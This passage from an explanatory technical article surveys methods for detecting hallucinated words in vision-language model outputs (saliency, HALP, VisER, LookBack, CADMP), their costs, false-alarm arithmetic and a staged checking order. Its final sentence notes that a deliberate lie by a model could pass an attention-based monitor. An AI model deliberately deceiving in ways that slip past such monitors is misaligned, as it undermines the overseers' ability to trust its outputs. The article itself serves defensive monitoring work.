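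It is unclear how well saliency separates the two groups. Zhang and colleagues report that 18–28% of words with a saliency above 0.9 were hallucinated, depending on the model. But 0.9 is about eight standard deviations above their mean for LLaVA's hallucinated words, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the analyses scale the score differently. Some confident errors also had high saliency.

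The absolute value discards the gradient's sign, so saliency can't show whether an earlier word supported "microwave" or counted against it. Zhang and colleagues also measure dependence on text, so a high score isn't evidence that the model used the photograph.

A simpler correction is to read each head's output, which already combines the attention weights with the value vectors. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on every head's output. Its AUROC averaged 75.0% on COCO captions, compared with 73.0% for a detector that uses raw attention weights. On POPE's yes/no questions, the figures were 95.9% and 95.1%. Including the value vectors helped a little, but the kind of task mattered far more, so a high score on POPE is a poor predictor of a detector's score on captions.

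### Predicting errors before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether a model's answer will be hallucinated before the model writes anything. They train a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token of the question, when the model has processed both the image and the question. They tested eight open vision-language models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 97% of a sample of 200.

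With the last layer's hidden state, the AUROC was between 89.6% and 93.5% for seven of the models and 61.4% for FastVLM-7B. Features from the image encoder alone averaged 69.4%, so most of the signal appears only after the model has combined the image with the question.

The overall scores partly reflect differences in difficulty between kinds of question. Within a single kind, the average AUROC was 86.3% for attributes such as colour, 69.4% for knowledge and identity, and 45.6% for video and the order of events. The probe was therefore no better than guessing on video and event-order questions, where a warning would have been most useful because the models hallucinated in 46.9% of their answers. The split between training and test questions may also have inflated the probe's scores. AMBER supplied 3,926 of the questions but has only 1,004 images, so the same images probably appear in both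 sets.

A probe like this can only mark a question as risky, so that the system declines to answer or passes the question to a stronger model. It can't flag the word "microwave", because the model hasn't generated it yet.

### Comparing support from the image and from the caption

"Microwave" may seem well supported inside the model because the picture shows one, or because the caption has just mentioned a kitchen and a stove. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, try to separate these sources using hidden states instead of attention weights. Half of their score is

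visual reliance = image support / (image support + text support)

Image support is the average similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the image tokens, with more weight on tokens that the logit lens decodes as that word. Text support is the average similarity between the word and the ten most similar words earlier in the caption. If "stove" has image support of 0.6 and text support of 0.4, its reliance is 0.60. If "microwave" has image support of 0.5 and text support of 0.6, its reliance is 0.45.

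The other half, visual evidence, is a score for how well the word fits the model's state at the end of the prompt. The score drops when the logit lens finds little trace of the word in the image tokens. This is meant to catch objects that the picture suggests but doesn't contain, such as skis in a picture of a skateboarder with poles.

VisER's AUROC on COCO captions averaged 84.9% across four models, compared with 79.8% for PAS and 78.1% for SVAR. Using a blank image lowered it from 86.2% to 71.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 83.8% to 61.9% on the 13-billion-parameter version. VisER therefore depends on the photograph, though much of its performance on the smaller model remains without it.

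Visual reliance is the less convincing half. It is supposed to compare the image with the text, yet using a blank image only lowered its result on the smaller model from 78.2% to 70.9%. Word position could explain this. Text support is based on the ten most similar earlier words, and later words have more to choose from, so their text support tends to be higher and their visual reliance lower. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare VisER with seven other scores, but not with word position.

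LLaVA-1.5-7B was also asked about each object in its captions, with questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?" On equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects, its answers were right only 67.8% of the time because it said yes too often. VisER was right 78.7% of the time and took 2.36 seconds, compared with 3.19 seconds for asking the model.

### Choosing among several answers

A system can also generate several answers and keep the best, instead of flagging errors. Systems usually choose by the model's confidence, but Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LookBack* that this confidence hardly depends on the image. With 25 candidates, choosing by a leading confidence score gave the same answer with and without the image in 36–64% of cases, compared with 4% by chance.

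LookBack adds attention to the score for each word:

word score = log p + α log A

Here p is the word's probability, A is the image's share of attention averaged over all heads and layers, and α sets how much A affects the score. With α = 0.5, a word with p = 0.9 and A = 0.04 gets log(0.9 × 0.2) = log 0.18. A less probable word with p = 0.6 and A = 0.25 gets a higher score, log(0.6 × 0.5) = log 0.30. The answer's score is a weighted average of its words' scores, with more weight on words with a larger A.

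On four benchmarks, LookBack beat the best competing method by an average of 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on the model. Cho and colleagues then kept the candidates fixed and scored them using a different image chosen at random. LookBack lost 90% of its advantage over random choice on captions and all of it on short questions. If the advantage had come only from favouring short answers, where words attend more to the image, most of it should have remained.

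Choosing among candidate answers is a better use of total attention than flagging single words, because all the candidates answer the same question about the same picture. But the best candidate may still be wrong. On the short questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.4% with random choice, 67.6% with LookBack and 92.5% with a perfect choice among the same 25 answers.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra model runs | Other costs |
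|---|---|---|
| HALP | None | 10–15 milliseconds for the probe |
| VisER | None if the system saves the hidden states | No more graphics memory than word probabilities need |
| LookBack | None for scoring, but 5 or 25 answers to choose from | One stored number per word |
| Gradient saliency | A backward pass for each candidate word | 30–40% more time per word |
| CADMP | One for each word checked | A classifier trained on labelled examples |

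CADMP needs a separate run for every word because each word has its own mask, so a caption with ten objects needs ten runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues couldn't compute saliency on a 72-billion-parameter model, even with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. LEMON has less overhead than these methods but more than the lightweight probes.

### When most alarms are false

Rarer errors make alarms less reliable, and a formula gives the size of the effect. If b is the share of bad descriptions, s the share of bad ones that the detector catches and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, then

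share of alarms that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Take a detector that catches 80% of bad descriptions and flags 20% of good ones, and apply it to 1,000 descriptions:

| | 20% are bad | 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Good and flagged | 160 | 198 |
| Alarms that are right | 50% | 3.9% |
| Bad and missed | 40 | 2 |

Both rates are realistic. Kogilathota and colleagues found that SmolVLM2-2.2B hallucinated in 20.5% of its answers to one type of question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated in 0.9% of its answers about relationships between objects.

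If 1% of descriptions are bad, a detector that catches 80% of them can flag only 0.8% of the good ones for half its alarms to be right. A second check is usually easier to get than a detector that accurate. The current detector flags 80% of bad descriptions and 20% of good ones, so each alarm multiplies the odds that a description is bad by 4. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, two independent alarms raise the odds to 16 to 99, a 14% chance, and it takes four to pass 50%. But requiring all four alarms would catch only 41% of the bad descriptions (0.8⁴).

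This also assumes that the alarms are independent given whether the description is bad. SVAR and PAS both use attention, so they wouldn't count as two independent alarms. A masking test or a different model is a better second check than another attention score.

### Who can read the weights

Only someone who runs the model can record its attention. Customers of a closed commercial model receive text and sometimes word probabilities, so they can't use CADMP, HALP, VisER or LookBack on it. They can still alter the photograph and see whether the description changes, or have another model check the description against the photograph.

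Running the model isn't always enough to get its attention weights, because fast attention code doesn't keep them. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, computes the weights in small blocks, uses them immediately and never stores the full table. Storing them all would take a lot of memory. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so a 100-word caption with about 650 tokens to attend to at each step would produce about 67 million weights.

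A monitor rarely needs all the attention weights. Cho and colleagues point out that LookBack can add up the image's share at each step and keep one number per word, or 100 for this caption. The stronger detectors need each head's share separately, which takes about 100,000 numbers. A developer using fast attention code would have to recompute the weights for the current word from its query and the stored keys, but this takes much less computation than building the full table.

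The third limit is harder to work around. Some recent models replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, which folds earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. These layers have no softmax weight for each earlier token, so there is no ordinary attention map to read. Examples include Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi Linear, which Moonshot AI released in 2025. Kimi Linear has full attention in one layer out of four.

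Wang and colleagues showed on Qwen3.5-9B that a partial map can be enough to find errors. It isn't enough to prove that a path is missing, because in such a model information about the photograph can also travel through the running summaries. Blocking every link to the image tokens in the full-attention layers leaves that route open, so a knockout experiment would have to remove the image from the summaries too.

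### An order for the checks

A developer with full access could begin with what costs almost nothing and save the extra runs for doubtful claims:

1. **Before the model writes,** confirm that an image has arrived and that it fits the question. A probe like HALP's can then send risky questions to a stronger model or a person.
2. **While it writes,** score each claim with a classifier that combines word probabilities, position, hidden states and each head's attention, since combined detectors have done better than attention alone. The threshold should come from the developer's own model, prompts and error rate.
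3. **For flagged claims,** cover the attended region or swap the photograph, and run the model again. If "microwave" stays just as probable, it may have come from the language prior, or from earlier text that did use the photograph. If it becomes much less probable, the model used that region but may have misread it.
4. **Whatever the result,** give the original photograph to a separate model and compare its answer with the claim. Asking for a list of the appliances is better than asking whether there is a microwave, given how readily LLaVA said yes.

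Only the last step compares the claim with the photograph without relying on the first model's reading of it. The second model can also make mistakes, especially if it learned the same language prior from similar data, so a person should decide the most important cases.

If 1% of 1,000 descriptions are bad, a screen like the one in the example would send 206 descriptions to the more demanding steps and miss two bad ones among the other 794. A random check of 100 of those 794 would have only about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two. If the main concern is deliberate falsehood, the separate model should see every description, because a lie can pass the attention screen as easily as an honest answer.
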